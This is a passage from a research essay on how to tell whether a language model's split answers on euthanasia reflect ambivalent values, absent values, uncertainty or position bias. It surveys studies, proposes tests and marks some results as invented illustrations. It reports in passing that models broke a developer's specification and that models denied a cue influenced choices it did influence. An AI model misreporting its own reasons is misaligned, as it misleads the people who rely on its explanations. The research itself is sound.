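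Rechecking probably doesn't cause the instability. When one model rechecked its reasoning on a case, the others did so 85.2% of the time, which suggests that something about the case prompted it. Good reasons on both sides would prompt rechecking, but so would a missing important fact that the model can't ask the poster for. To distinguish ambivalence from uncertainty, researchers would need to supply the missing facts and see whether the verdicts became stable.

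Another approach is to check whether a model appeals to the same values each time it argues a case. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) sampled ten long answers to each question and inferred from each which values the model put first. These priorities were more consistent after post-training, and more consistent on everyday dilemmas than on opinion questions about subjects such as crime and politics. An ambivalent model's priorities should vary on contested issues, but so would those of a model that borrowed its arguments at random from its training text.

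### Conflicts in the developers' own principles

Developers may also train competing values into models deliberately. In *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how Claude should think and behave, Anthropic generally favours "good values and judgment over strict rules" and asks the model to weigh many considerations together. This seems sensible because no rulebook could cover every case, but a model can then learn two values without learning which should take priority in a particular conflict.

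Such documents, often called specifications, can affect what a model values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on texts discussing a specification before the usual fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values if those texts discussed different specifications. A specification that contains a conflict could plausibly produce the same conflict in a model's values.

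In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) drew random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations. They then had models write more than 300,000 requests in which the two values in a pair clash. In one, a user wants a thrilling story about two 14-year-olds who shoplift, with no moral lesson. Twelve models from four companies answered the requests, and another model rated how strongly each answer favoured each value. The twelve models' answers diverged substantially on more than 70,000 requests.

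The researchers then compared the answers of five OpenAI models with OpenAI's published specification. All five models broke the specification, or arguably did, on 9.7% of the requests where they disagreed most and 0.7% of those where they disagreed least. Some requests had no fully compliant answer. For example, if a model was asked for information that could serve either research or harm, giving it would break a safety rule, and refusing would break the instruction to "assume best intentions". The specification was also hard to interpret. Three models that judged compliance agreed with each other only about 70% of the time.

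This is good evidence that the specification contained conflicts, but it doesn't show that any model was ambivalent. The study measured disagreement between models, and five models could disagree even if each resolved the same conflict firmly.

Which outcome is more likely depends on the training. Suppose the principles leave a type of case open, and 60% of the training examples favour the patient's choice while 40% favour protecting life. A model that learns by imitating these examples, and does not distinguish between the cases, will tend to favour the patient's choice 60% of the time, which gives a flip rate of 0.48. A model that learns only by maximizing reward will tend to give the slightly better-rewarded answer every time. Post-training usually combines both methods, so a conflict in the specification could lead to frequent flips or to none.

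A conflict can also be about whether to answer at all. When a user demands a yes or no on euthanasia, OpenAI's principle of following instructions, within limits, conflicts with its policy of neutrality. A model in which the two conflict might comply one time and decline the next, or give an arbitrary verdict, without having any competing values about euthanasia itself.

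## Is a model one respondent or many?

In a panel study, researchers interview the same person twice. Even someone who has forgotten the first interview comes to the second with the same upbringing, friends and habits of mind. If a researcher asks a model about euthanasia in two separate conversations, the same trained network produces both replies, but neither conversation contains any trace of the other. This may be like interviewing one person who has forgotten the first interview, or like interviewing two people. In the second case, opposite answers would show a disagreement between two respondents, not a change of mind.

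### Candidates for the respondent

The obvious candidate for a single respondent is the network's weights, the numbers learned in training, because they are the same in every conversation. But the same weights can produce very different behaviour in different contexts, which makes it hard to describe them with one set of beliefs and desires. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews this objection and the alternatives. The hardware is a poor candidate because one conversation may pass through servers in several cities, while a single chip processes many conversations at once.

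That leaves the model as it runs in one conversation. Chalmers (2025), in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, similarly argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the conversation and its memory. Beckmann and Butlin add two candidates based on personas, by which they mean stable characters with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits. The respondent could be the persona active in one stretch of one conversation, or the persona wherever it appears. In the second case, everyone talking to the same assistant is talking to one respondent with many separate branches.

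| If the respondent is | Two fresh conversations involve | Opposite answers are |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The weights | One respondent | A change of answer |
| The assistant character, wherever it appears | One respondent, if both reach that character | A change of answer |
| The model or character in one conversation | Two respondents | A disagreement |

The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that even a single conversation has one lasting subject, because he thinks little more than the transcript connects each step to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model also carries internal signals forward. For example, when Claude had to write a line rhyming with "grab it", an internal feature for "rabbit" was active before the line began and influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. No such signals pass between separate conversations.

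### Role-play and perspectives

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) compare a chatbot to an improvising actor. They imagine a game of 20 questions in which the model has to think of an object and the user tries to guess it. When the user gives up, the model names an object that fits all its earlier answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the model sometimes names a different object that fits just as well, so it can't have settled on an object at the start.

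They argue that a model doesn't settle on one character either. It maintains a range of possible characters, which they call a superposition, and each exchange narrows the range. They see no true voice behind the characters and write that "it is role-play all the way down". On this view, the network itself has no values about euthanasia, but a character it plays can appear to have them, and the first answer helps determine which character that is.

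However, Shanahan and colleagues were mainly describing base models. They also note that a model could avoid the problem in the guessing game by recording the object it has chosen in a hidden monologue. Current models that reason before answering can do this, though only within one conversation.

Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, also reject the idea of a model as an individual. They gave a 2023 version of ChatGPT a questionnaire on ten personal values after showing it unrelated material, such as a conversation about chess or a Wikipedia paragraph about jazz. They also varied the question format, including by writing the questions as computer code. The conversation topic and the format each significantly changed the scores on all ten values, and the paragraphs about music significantly changed nine. For instance,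 the model scored lower on benevolence when the question appeared as C++ code than in a chat.

These results show that the shifts weren't due to chance, but not that they were large enough to reverse a verdict on a contested issue. Context affects people too, as the Cold War question about communist reporters showed, though Kovač and colleagues argue that people's values are much more stable than those models express. *Stick to your Role!* (2024) found that the Mistral and Qwen families expressed more stable values than Llama 2 did. When models played assigned characters, the characters' ranking on a given value did not reliably hold, and it became less stable as conversations grew longer, so even a single conversation may not have one stable respondent.

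### The case for one assistant character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, two fresh conversations would normally reach the same respondent. *Story Imprinting* (2026) offers some support for treating the Assistant as one character among others, because assistants trained on third-person stories about people took on traits of the characters they resembled.

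In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the Assistant character inside three open models. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded its internal activity. The roles differed mainly in how closely they resembled the default Assistant, and the order of the roles on this scale was nearly the same in all three models. Post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to the Assistant. Coding and practical questions kept the models in character, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature made them drift. A model might therefore answer a survey question about assisted dying as a different character from the one that answers a distressed relative late in a long conversation.

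A model's preferences also depend on the character it is playing. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, found an internal direction that predicted which tasks a model would choose. In one model, pushing its activity along this direction changed its choices. The same direction worked when a prompt made the model play an evil character, whose preferences tended to be the opposite of the Assistant's. The characters seem to share a mechanism that tracks the preferences of whichever one is active. This favours the view that preferences belong to the character rather than the weights.

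However, the Assistant's preferences may not belong only to that character. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete a user's message rather than write its own reply. The message described a coin toss that would decide whether the model worked out dice odds or planned to poison a city's water supply. The model continued with the harmless outcome 88% of the time and the harmful one 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences had apparently affected text written as the user. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the character explains.

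Even a single, stable character may have no settled view on euthanasia. A novelist can show that a hero is patient and honest without establishing what he thinks about assisted dying. Marks and colleagues discuss the idea that post-training acts as evidence about what the Assistant is like. If that evidence leaves the Assistant's view on euthanasia open, the model may answer differently in each conversation, even though each reply sounds decided.

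### An undecided agent or a divided crowd?

Suppose a researcher asks a model the same ten questions in each of 20 conversations. Each question sets a patient's choice against the protection of life, for example by asking whether doctors may withdraw life support at a patient's request. "Yes" favours the patient's choice in only half the questions, so that a habit of saying yes isn't mistaken for a view. The 20 answers to each question divide about evenly between yes and no.

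An undecided agent could produce an even split of answers by being equally likely to take either side each time. A group of decided agents could too. If the respondent in half of the conversations favours the patient's choice 90% of the time, and the respondent in the other half favours protecting life 90% of the time, the answers will also split evenly overall.

To tell these cases apart, the researcher can compare variation between conversations with variation within them. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) uses a measure of this kind, the intraclass correlation, for simulated survey respondents:

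intraclass correlation = between variance / (between variance + within variance)

Each answer scores 1 if it favours the patient's choice and 0 if it favours protecting life. In the crowd, the average score is 0.9 in half of the conversations and 0.1 in the others. Both are 0.4 away from the overall average of 0.5, so the variance between conversations is 0.4², or 0.16. The variance within each conversation is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. For the undecided agent, every conversation has a long-run average of 0.5, so all the variance is within conversations.

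| | Undecided agent | Decided crowd |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers favouring the patient's choice | 50% | 50% |
| Flip rate, same question in two conversations | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Variance between conversations | 0 | 0.16 |
| Variance within conversations | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Intraclass correlation | 0 | 0.64 |

In a real sample, the averages would also vary by chance, but 20 conversations should be enough to see the difference. With the undecided agent, about 18 of them would contain between three and seven answers in favour of the patient's choice. With the crowd, about 19 would contain at least eight answers on the same side.

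If a model that gives divided answers is like a crowd, its members disagree with each other but none of them is ambivalent, as in a country where half the people firmly support assisted dying and half firmly oppose it. If the model is a single undecided agent, it may be ambivalent, but it may also have no relevant values.

A high correlation doesn't prove that a model is a crowd, either. The teacher in Zaller and Feldman's survey sounded firm in both interviews but took opposite sides. We call the teacher ambivalent because both interviews were with one person. A model could likewise have two competing values, with one or the other dominating throughout each conversation. The same answers from 20 conversations would show one ambivalent respondent if the same Assistant gave them all, or a crowd if each conversation had its own respondent, so the conclusion depends on what counts as one respondent.

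A model's answers can agree closely across separate conversations when the prompt describes the respondent in detail. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, models played people with given profiles. The intraclass correlation, with answers grouped by simulated person, was about 0.97 to 0.98 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and 0.60 to 0.77 for GPT-5.4-mini. Differences between the profiles help to raise these figures, but the figures suggest that some models can return to the same character in a new conversation when the prompt specifies who is answering, which a bare question about euthanasia doesn't do.

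### When a model can read its earlier answers

A model may also be consistent within a conversation only because it can read its earlier answers. Suppose it starts each conversation with no view on any of the ten questions, picks a side at random on the first, and then sticks to that side 90% of the time. The results would look almost exactly like those of the decided crowd.

Kovač and colleagues avoided this problem by asking every question separately, so that the model never saw its earlier answers. In the invented example, the researcher could hold 20 opening conversations on an unrelated subject, make ten copies of each, and ask one question per copy. If an opening brought out a character with settled views, its ten copies should lean the same way, even though none contains an earlier answer about the end of life. If copies of the same opening agree no more often than copies of different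 openings, the agreement in the original conversations probably came from the model rereading its earlier answers. However, a character might form only once the subject comes up.

A small experiment by Beckmann and Butlin suggests that rereading and staying in character are hard to separate. They took a conversation that had led Qwen 3 32B to present itself as conscious and edited the stored internal activity from the model's earlier turns, without changing the words. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the edit and a "language model" every time with it. The model was evidently rebuilding its character partly from the stored activity of its earlier replies.

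People also stay consistent partly by remembering what they have said. But if a model's first answer is random, its later agreement with that answer is not evidence that it had a value beforehand.

### What separate conversations share

If separate conversations shared only a habit such as agreeing with everything, there would be little reason to treat the model as one respondent. That possibility is a serious one, because Meyer and colleagues attributed most of the differences between models on a personality inventory to this habit. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, tested whether anything more specific persists. Ten open models rated more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how pleasant, how exciting or how moral each word is. With five repetitions, this produced 74.9 million ratings. The researchers divided each rating into parts:

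rating = overall average + word + model + (model × word) + noise

The "word" part is what the models agree on, and the "model" part is response style, such as giving high ratings to everything. The "model × word" part is the individuality the researchers were looking for. Suppose the average rating is 5, the models on average rate a certain word one point higher, and one model rates everything half a point higher. We would expect that model to rate the word 6.5. If it keeps giving 8, the extra 1.5 points reflect how it rates that word in particular.

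Individuality accounted for an average of 16.9% of the variation, from 4.8% for pleasantness to 34.0% for how strongly a word is associated with men or women. In simulated data with no individuality, the figure stayed below 0.033%. A model's peculiarities on one scale were also easier to predict from its own peculiarities on the other scales than from other models' peculiarities.

The models rated each word in a separate prompt, so they couldn't have copied their earlier ratings. This is good evidence that something more specific than response style carries over from one conversation to the next. It counts against treating two conversations with the same model as interviews with two unrelated people.

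Lasting differences between models don't rule out the possibility that each model is a crowd. Two towns can differ in lasting ways because they have different mixtures of believers and atheists, although neither town has a mind of its own. If different characters answered on different repetitions, the differences between them would appear as noise in Kriegmair and Wulff's analysis. Response style and noise together made up about half of the variation, and response style was unusually important in the ratings of morality. Rating a single word is also very different from judging a case of euthanasia.

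*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) reports a similar contrast between single answers and averages. When 50 models saw three identical questionnaire items twice, their two answers matched exactly 70.5% of the time. But on 35 items that appeared in two different questionnaires, the models' average scores correlated at 0.915. Response style could explain some of that stability. It could also arise if each model answers as many different respondents, mixed in the same proportions each time.

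### What it takes to have a value

On a dispositional account, having a value means tending to choose, argue and act in certain ways in relevant circumstances. A glass can be fragile without ever breaking, and an agent can value life even if it sometimes approves of euthanasia. On this account, there is a factual difference between absent and ambivalent values, even when two models both approve of euthanasia half the time. Details such as the patient's pain should still affect the ambivalent model's answers, but not those of a model with no relevant values. The difference can be one of degree, though, because tendencies can be so weak that calling them values would be arbitrary.

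We also have to decide whose tendencies count. The weights tend to produce kind answers when the prompt calls for a helpful assistant and cruel ones when it calls for a villain. If all these tendencies belonged to one agent, it would value almost everything. The dispositional account therefore applies better to a character, such as the helpful assistant, than to the weights.

According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it predicts its behaviour well enough. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, as summarised by Beckmann and Butlin, add that the attributions should be fairly simple and should not divide the system too finely. Predictive accuracy can therefore help decide how many respondents there are. In the crowd example, a researcher who knows one answer from a conversation can predict another from the same conversation with 82%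 accuracy instead of 50%, so it is worth recognising two kinds of respondent. For the undecided agent, dividing up the conversations doesn't improve the predictions.

Interpretationists can treat the choice between absence and ambivalence in the same way. If attributing two competing values to the model predicts how its answers change from case to case, and assuming its answers are random does not, the model is ambivalent. If both descriptions predict its behaviour equally well in every case, there is no further fact about which is true.

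Others require suitable internal states as well. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for both internal representations and dispositions to act. If internal states matter, one model could have ambivalent values and another none, even if the two always behaved identically. The first might weigh a representation of suffering against a representation of life, while the second gave both answers equal odds. Questioning the models could not reveal this difference, so researchers would have to look inside them. A direction like the one Gilg and colleagues found is a start, but it shows how much a character favours a task, not whether two values conflict.

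Shanahan's later work, *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), takes an approach inspired by the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which describing how people use a word can leave "nothing unsaid" about its meaning. Once we have described when a model's answers change and what changes them, asking whether the model really has values may add nothing. "Absent" and "ambivalent" would still differ in meaning, because they lead us to expect different answers when the details of the case change.

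## Which tests could tell the explanations apart?

A researcher can test a model's stability under conditions that are hard to arrange with people. A model with fixed weights starts each new conversation with no memory of the earlier question and hasn't changed since it was asked, so it meets two conditions that Jenke and King set for measuring instability. The researcher only has to switch off any memory feature and check that the company hasn't updated the model.

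Being able to repeat a question many times is an even bigger advantage. A two-wave panel survey gives only two answers per person to each question, but a model can be asked each one 400 times. At a temperature of 1, that is usually enough to estimate p, the model's probability of saying yes, to within about five percentage points.

The same rate of choosing an option can have several causes. Ghafouri and colleagues note that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference for A. The usual statistical models of noisy choice can't distinguish a weak preference from having no preference, or from reacting to features such as the order of the options.

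Three hypothetical models each answer "Should euthanasia be legal?" 400 times, with "yes" listed as the first option half the time and "no" listed first the other half. Each model answers yes 200 times.

- The locked model always picks the last option.
- The empty model has no value that bears on euthanasia and picks at random.
- The ambivalent model values both relieving suffering and protecting life, about equally.

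The results given for these models below are invented, but they illustrate how the tests work.

### Changing the options

The simplest test is to compare the half of the sample where yes is listed first with the half where it is listed last. The locked model never answers yes in the first case and always does in the second. The other two models answer yes about half the time in both.

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, found a case of position bias that looked like indecision. They offered a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a choice between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. When they set a deadline of one to five years, only the $20,000 could arrive in time. The model chose the larger sum 47% to 53% of the time, but it chose the same option in both orders of presentation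 on at most 6% of the pairs, so position almost always determined its choice.

With no deadline, the same model chose the larger sum about 96% of the time, whichever option came first. A model may therefore follow position on one question and a real preference on another. Perhaps it falls back on position when nothing else decides the answer. An indifferent model could sensibly break a tie that way, and a model with no relevant value could have the same habit. The researcher should look for a format that stops the model from following position, such as letting it reason first, and use that format for the remaining tests.

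The researcher can also let the model choose "no opinion", "equal", "torn" or "I need more information". Its choices would almost settle which explanation is right if models described themselves accurately. But a developer may have trained the model to say that it has no opinion, and a model might be ambivalent without any single reply showing conflict, like the teacher who wanted more public spending in May and less in June.

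A model may also choose "torn" or "no opinion" when neither fits. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tested four models on questions about people's preferences, some of which could not be answered from the descriptions provided. In free replies, the models did much worse on the unanswerable questions, often because they filled the gap with an assumption. On one type of question, adding a "not enough information" option helped Gemini 2.5 Pro recognise when this was true, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 also started choosing it when the description did give an answer. A researcher should therefore also offer "torn" and "no opinion" on questions where the model is firm, such as whether slavery is wrong. If the model chooses them there too, choosing them on euthanasia is weak evidence that it is ambivalent or has no view.

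A test can let the model choose both options instead of asking it to describe itself. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) let 138 people choose as many items as they liked from each of 50 menus of consumer goods. Most people's choices approximately fitted a consistent ranking with at least one tie. A model could similarly be allowed to approve both of two laws, after being told that a program would then pick one at random. But an indifferent model and an ambivalent one might each approve both laws, so this test can't distinguish them.

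### Relevant reasons and irrelevant cues

If the model is ambivalent, relevant reasons should change its answers. To test this, the researcher adds one sentence to the euthanasia question. It might say that many patients who ask to die are in pain that no drug relieves, or that some are under pressure from relatives. A third version says that many live in towns that have recently flooded, which is irrelevant to the question but takes about as many words and is about as distressing.

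The ambivalent model answers yes 80% of the time after the sentence about pain, 20% after the one about pressure and 50% after the one about floods. The empty model answers yes 50% of the time after each sentence, and so does the locked model when the researcher averages over both orders. An indifferent model's answers should not change either, because its settled judgement already takes pain and pressure into account.

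Real models respond to both relevant and irrelevant additions. Sauter and Schirmer found that most relevant additions, such as better consequences or a personal relationship, made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break a moral rule. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short stories about unrelated events, such as a pleasant picnic or a foul smell, before moral dilemmas. In ambiguous dilemmas, including one about a relative's wish for assisted suicide, the stories changed the probability of a given choice by an average of 10 to 21 points, depending on the model.

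Shaw and colleagues averaged the size of the changes regardless of direction, while Sauter and Schirmer measured the average shift towards one side, so their results don't show that picnics influence models more than consequences do. If a story raised the probability by 15 points in half the dilemmas and lowered it by 15 in the rest, the first measure would be 15 and the second would be 0. Also, three of the four models in Shaw and colleagues' study were small. The direction of a change is therefore better evidence than its size. The researcher should predict the direction for each sentence in advance and check the predictions on many cases.

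A model with no values on the issue could still pass this test if it treats the sentence about pain as a hint that the user wants a yes. To check for this suggestibility, the researcher needs cues that favour a side without giving a reason. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, tested five model families with pairs of opposite cues. For instance, the user would say in one cue that they would be really happy if the model favoured one group, and in the opposite cue that they would be really happy if it favoured the other. The questions concerned social stereotypes, everyday dilemmas and which people to save from death.

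The cues changed choices by an average of 12 to 18 points, compared with 1 to 2.5 points when the researchers repeated the original questions. In an extreme case, DeepSeek split almost evenly between two age groups on some of the stereotype questions, choosing one group 47% of the time. Adding a sentence about which group "a helpful and thoughtful AI assistant" would favour changed this to 2% or 95%, depending on the group named.

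Opposite cues can also reveal a preference behind an even split. If a model has no preference, matched cues should move it equally far in both directions. But in about 40% of the evenly split cases on saving people and on stereotypes, one cue had a significantly larger effect than its opposite. On everyday dilemmas, this happened in only 9% of such cases. These unequal effects suggest a hidden preference, although a cue may be more persuasive when it names one group than the other. Some cues also backfired on the questions about saving people, where 18% of the significant effects went against the cue.

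Asking the model what influenced its choice isn't a reliable test. In 78% of the backfires that Blandfort and colleagues followed up, the model correctly identified the cue but denied that it had affected the choice.

### Supplying information

To test for uncertainty, the researcher can tell the model how a proposed law would work. An uncertain model might answer yes 95% of the time if told that the law has strong safeguards against coercion, and 5% if told that they are weak. An ambivalent model might answer yes 60% and 40% of the time, because the safeguards affect its answers but resolve only part of the conflict. The empty and locked models stay at 50% in both cases.

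If adding facts to the prompt doesn't settle the answers, uncertainty could still explain the instability, since the researcher may have supplied the wrong facts. The additions also make the prompt longer, so a passage of the same length with no useful information should serve as a comparison.

### The small-improvement test

Philosophers have a way of testing whether two options that seem evenly matched are really equal. Joseph Raz imagined a choice between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither seems better. If they were exactly equal, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one, but that doesn't seem right either. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, called this the small-improvement argument. In general terms, with A+ as a slightly improved version of A:

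1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A and B are not equally good.

The conclusion follows because if A and B were equal, anything better than A would also be better than B. The argument is about which option really is better, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces a similar argument about preferences back to the 1950s, and we can test a model's preferences.

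Suppose a model is asked whether to keep a ban on euthanasia or legalise it under a review panel, and it chooses legalisation half the time. The researcher then improves the proposed law slightly, so that the panel prevents one more coerced death every ten years without delaying anyone. A model that is indifferent between the options should now choose legalisation almost every time, because nothing else separates them. An ambivalent model should remain almost evenly split, since one death in ten years hardly changes the conflict between relieving suffering and protecting life. It should clearly favour legalisation only after a large improvement, such as a panel that prevents every coerced death. A model with no values on the issue would still choose legalisation half the time even then.

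The earlier formula for moral choices, p = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ / s)), shows how large these effects could be. Here θ is how strongly the model favours the law, and a smaller s makes p respond more sharply to changes in θ. Both models start at θ = 0, so p is 0.5. Suppose s is 0.01 for the indifferent model and 0.25 for the ambivalent one, and that the small improvement adds 0.05 to θ while the large one adds 0.5. The small improvement then raises p to 0.99 for the indifferent model but only to 0.55 for the ambivalent model, for which the large improvement raises p to 0.88.

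Twenty replies would usually be enough to distinguish 55% from 99%. Distinguishing 55% from the empty model's 50% would take about 1,600 replies to each version of the question, so testing the large improvement would separate ambivalence from absence with far fewer replies.

A model with one noisy scale of values could produce the same 55% and 88%. To rule this out, the researcher can ask the model to choose between the improved law and the original. The ambivalent model should choose the improved law about 99% of the time, because there is nothing to trade off. A model whose choices are all equally noisy, with s at 0.25, should choose it only 55% of the time.

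The ambivalent model would also break the rule that Chawla and colleagues used to test for a single noisy ranking. It chooses the improved law over the original 99% of the time and the original over the ban 50% of the time. Under the rule, it should then choose the improved law over the ban at least 99% of the time, but it does so only 55% of the time.

Uncertainty could cause the same pattern. A model's information might be enough to establish that preventing a coerced death improves the law, but not enough to compare the law with the ban. Philosophers have made this objection to the original argument, suggesting that Raz's careers may be comparable but we don't know enough to compare them. Others say that "better" is too vague to settle the comparison. Chang argues that the options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. The information test can help identify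 ignorance, but a model's choices would probably look much the same under vagueness and parity.

The empty model is also an extreme case. A real model with no view on euthanasia itself would probably still prefer fewer coerced deaths. If it had no other preferences about the choice, the small improvement would decide its answer, and it would look indifferent.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues ran a similar test with money, giving small Qwen models 27 choices between a sum today and a larger sum later. They raised the later sum until the answer changed or the sum reached 20 times the immediate one. Qwen3-4B changed its answer on 26 of the 27 questions when it replied directly, but on only 10 when it reasoned first. In one case with reasoning, it still chose $31 today over $620 in a week. A researcher who had used only the reasoning format might have concluded that a larger sum had little effect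 on this model's choices. The more likely cause is that its written reasoning kept repeating that immediate money is useful.

In another case, the model was playing a patient with a heroin addiction. It preferred $47 today to $924 in 160 days, but switched when the later sum rose to $925. Any model that always gives the same answer to the same question has to switch at some amount, so a one-dollar change at the threshold isn't strange in itself, although Rios-Sialer and colleagues treat switches like this as a sign that the model lacks coherent preferences. It is stranger that the model chose to wait about five months only when the later sum was almost 20 times as large. Asking 100 times at each amount would also show whether the probability of choosing the later sum changed suddenly or gradually, which the small-improvement test requires knowing.

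### Related answers and conduct

If a model has a value, it should affect more than one question. The researcher could write 20 cases that vary the patient's pain and the pressure from relatives, then ask about euthanasia and about withdrawing life support in separate conversations. Across the cases, the correlation between the shares of yes answers to the two questions is 0.8 for the ambivalent model and about zero for the empty and locked models.

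Some of the correlation could come from the shared description of the patient, so the researcher should also ask something to which pain and pressure are irrelevant, such as whether the hospital may send the patient's bills by email. The model also has to use terms the way the researcher does. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" can be perfectly consistent while rating something other than what the researcher intended. A model could likewise give steady answers about "euthanasia" while applying the word to cases the researcher meant to exclude.

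Tests of a model's conduct are harder to score, but they can work even when the model has a policy of neutrality. A model that won't say whether euthanasia should be legal may still agree to draft rules for a hospice in a country where euthanasia is legal. If the model has ambivalent values, it should set shorter waiting times when the instructions mention severe pain and add more checks when they mention pressure from relatives. If it has no values on the issue, its drafts should not vary in this way. The content of any single draft would prove little, because the model could have copied it from existing hospice rules.

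### Invented issues

Questions about invented issues could provide a baseline by showing how the same model answers when it can't have a view. In *Fictitious issues revisited*, Sturgis and Smith (2010) found that a significant minority of the British public were willing to evaluate such issues.

*PhantomBench* (2026) offers a way to invent issues to ask models about, by combining words or parts of words from real terms into plausible new ones and discarding any that appear in a web-scale collection of text. Names from novels or games would be unreliable because a model may recognise them from its training, as *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* points out.

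Suppose the researcher asks whether councils should permit "lateral tarn indexing". The locked model still picks the last option, and the other two answer at random. The ambivalent model's random answers differ clearly from its answers on euthanasia, which respond to reasons. The empty model behaves the same way on both issues, which is good evidence that it has no value relevant to euthanasia either.

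The test fails if the model answers that the term doesn't exist, or if the name suggests a benefit, as "Monetary Control Act" did. Consistent "no" answers might also reflect a general value, distrust of unfamiliar policies, rather than one about tarns.

### The results side by side

The table shows the three models' results. Percentages are for yes or for the law, averaged over both orders of the options unless otherwise noted in the row. The row on extra options assumes that the empty and ambivalent models describe themselves accurately.

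| Test | Locked | Empty | Ambivalent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original question | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Yes comes first / last | 0% / 100% | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% |
| Extra options | Picks the last one | "No opinion" | "Torn" |
| Reminder of pain / pressure | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 80% / 20% |
| Irrelevant sentence | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Strong / weak safeguards | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 60% / 40% |
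| Small / large improvement | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 55% / 88% |
| Improved law over the original | 50% | 50% | 99% |
| Correlation with life-support answers | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Invented issue | Picks the last option | Random | Random |

Other explanations could also produce an even split, and the next table shows what to expect from each. "Randomness" here means that the model has a single scale of values, but its preference on that scale is too weak to outweigh the noise.

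| Test | Indifference | Uncertainty | Randomness | Suggestibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Options reversed | No change, unless position breaks ties | No change | No change | No change |
| Reminder of a reason | No change | Moves if the reason is new to it | Little change | Follows the apparent hint |
| User states a wish | May go along with it | No change | No change | Follows it |
| Facts supplied | May break the tie | Answers become firm | Little change | Follows any hint in them |
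| Small improvement | Chooses the improved law | Little change | Little change | Little change, unless it seems like a hint |
| Slightly improved law against the original | Chooses the improved law | Chooses the improved law | Nearly even | Probably chooses the improved law |

### Looking inside the model

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also examined the internal activity of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to learn why it favours quick or delayed rewards. Using activity at layer 26, a simple classifier identified whether the text was oriented towards the short or the long term with 99.2% accuracy. To find which components affected the choice, they copied one component's activity from one prompt into the model's processing of another and measured how much the answer changed. Four methods pointed to layers 17 to 35, roughly the upper half of the network.

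The researchers could also change the model's preference. Adding a particular pattern of activity at layer 22 multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4, which would raise a 50% chance to 77%. Adding the opposite pattern made short-term answers more likely. Stronger interventions made the model's writing worse.

The study also shows why finding a concept inside a model isn't enough. The classifier worked best at layer 26, but adding the pattern worked best at layers 19 to 22. The model's activity also distinguished time spans ranging from seconds to centuries in an orderly way, yet its choice depended on position when the deadlines were one to five years. Similarly, any model that understands a question about euthanasia must represent suffering and death in some form, whether or not it has values concerning them.

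Ambivalence involves two values that can both be strong at once, unlike time preference, which runs along a single scale. To test for it, researchers would need an open model whose answers about euthanasia stayed split when they reversed the options. They would look for one pattern of activity that followed the patient's suffering and another that followed the threat to life, using cases that varied one while holding the other fixed. Then they would weaken each pattern in turn. If the model is ambivalent, weakening the suffering pattern should make it answer yes less often, and weakening the threat pattern should make it answer yes more often. The same changes should also affect its answers about life support, while weakening random patterns should do little. If the model lacks these values, neither change should affect its answers.

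Even then, the researchers might have found a mechanism that handles judgements of every kind. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) studied attention heads, components that bring in information from earlier words, in 14 open models. They identified heads that changed moral verdicts, then tested them on pairs of phrases that differed in either a moral standard or another kind of standard, such as etiquette or prudence. The heads were about as important for the other judgements as for the moral ones. A separate set of internal features that had seemed to detect moral content mostly responded to the word "morally".

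Removing the heads did reduce the difference between the models' responses to acceptable and unacceptable behaviour by 37% to 39%, compared with 1% to 3% for ten heads chosen at random. A study of euthanasia would need similar controls, including matched questions on other subjects and versions of the euthanasia questions that describe the practice without naming it. The researchers should also find the components with one set of cases and test them on another, because Liga and colleagues show that testing on the same cases makes components look more specialised than they are.

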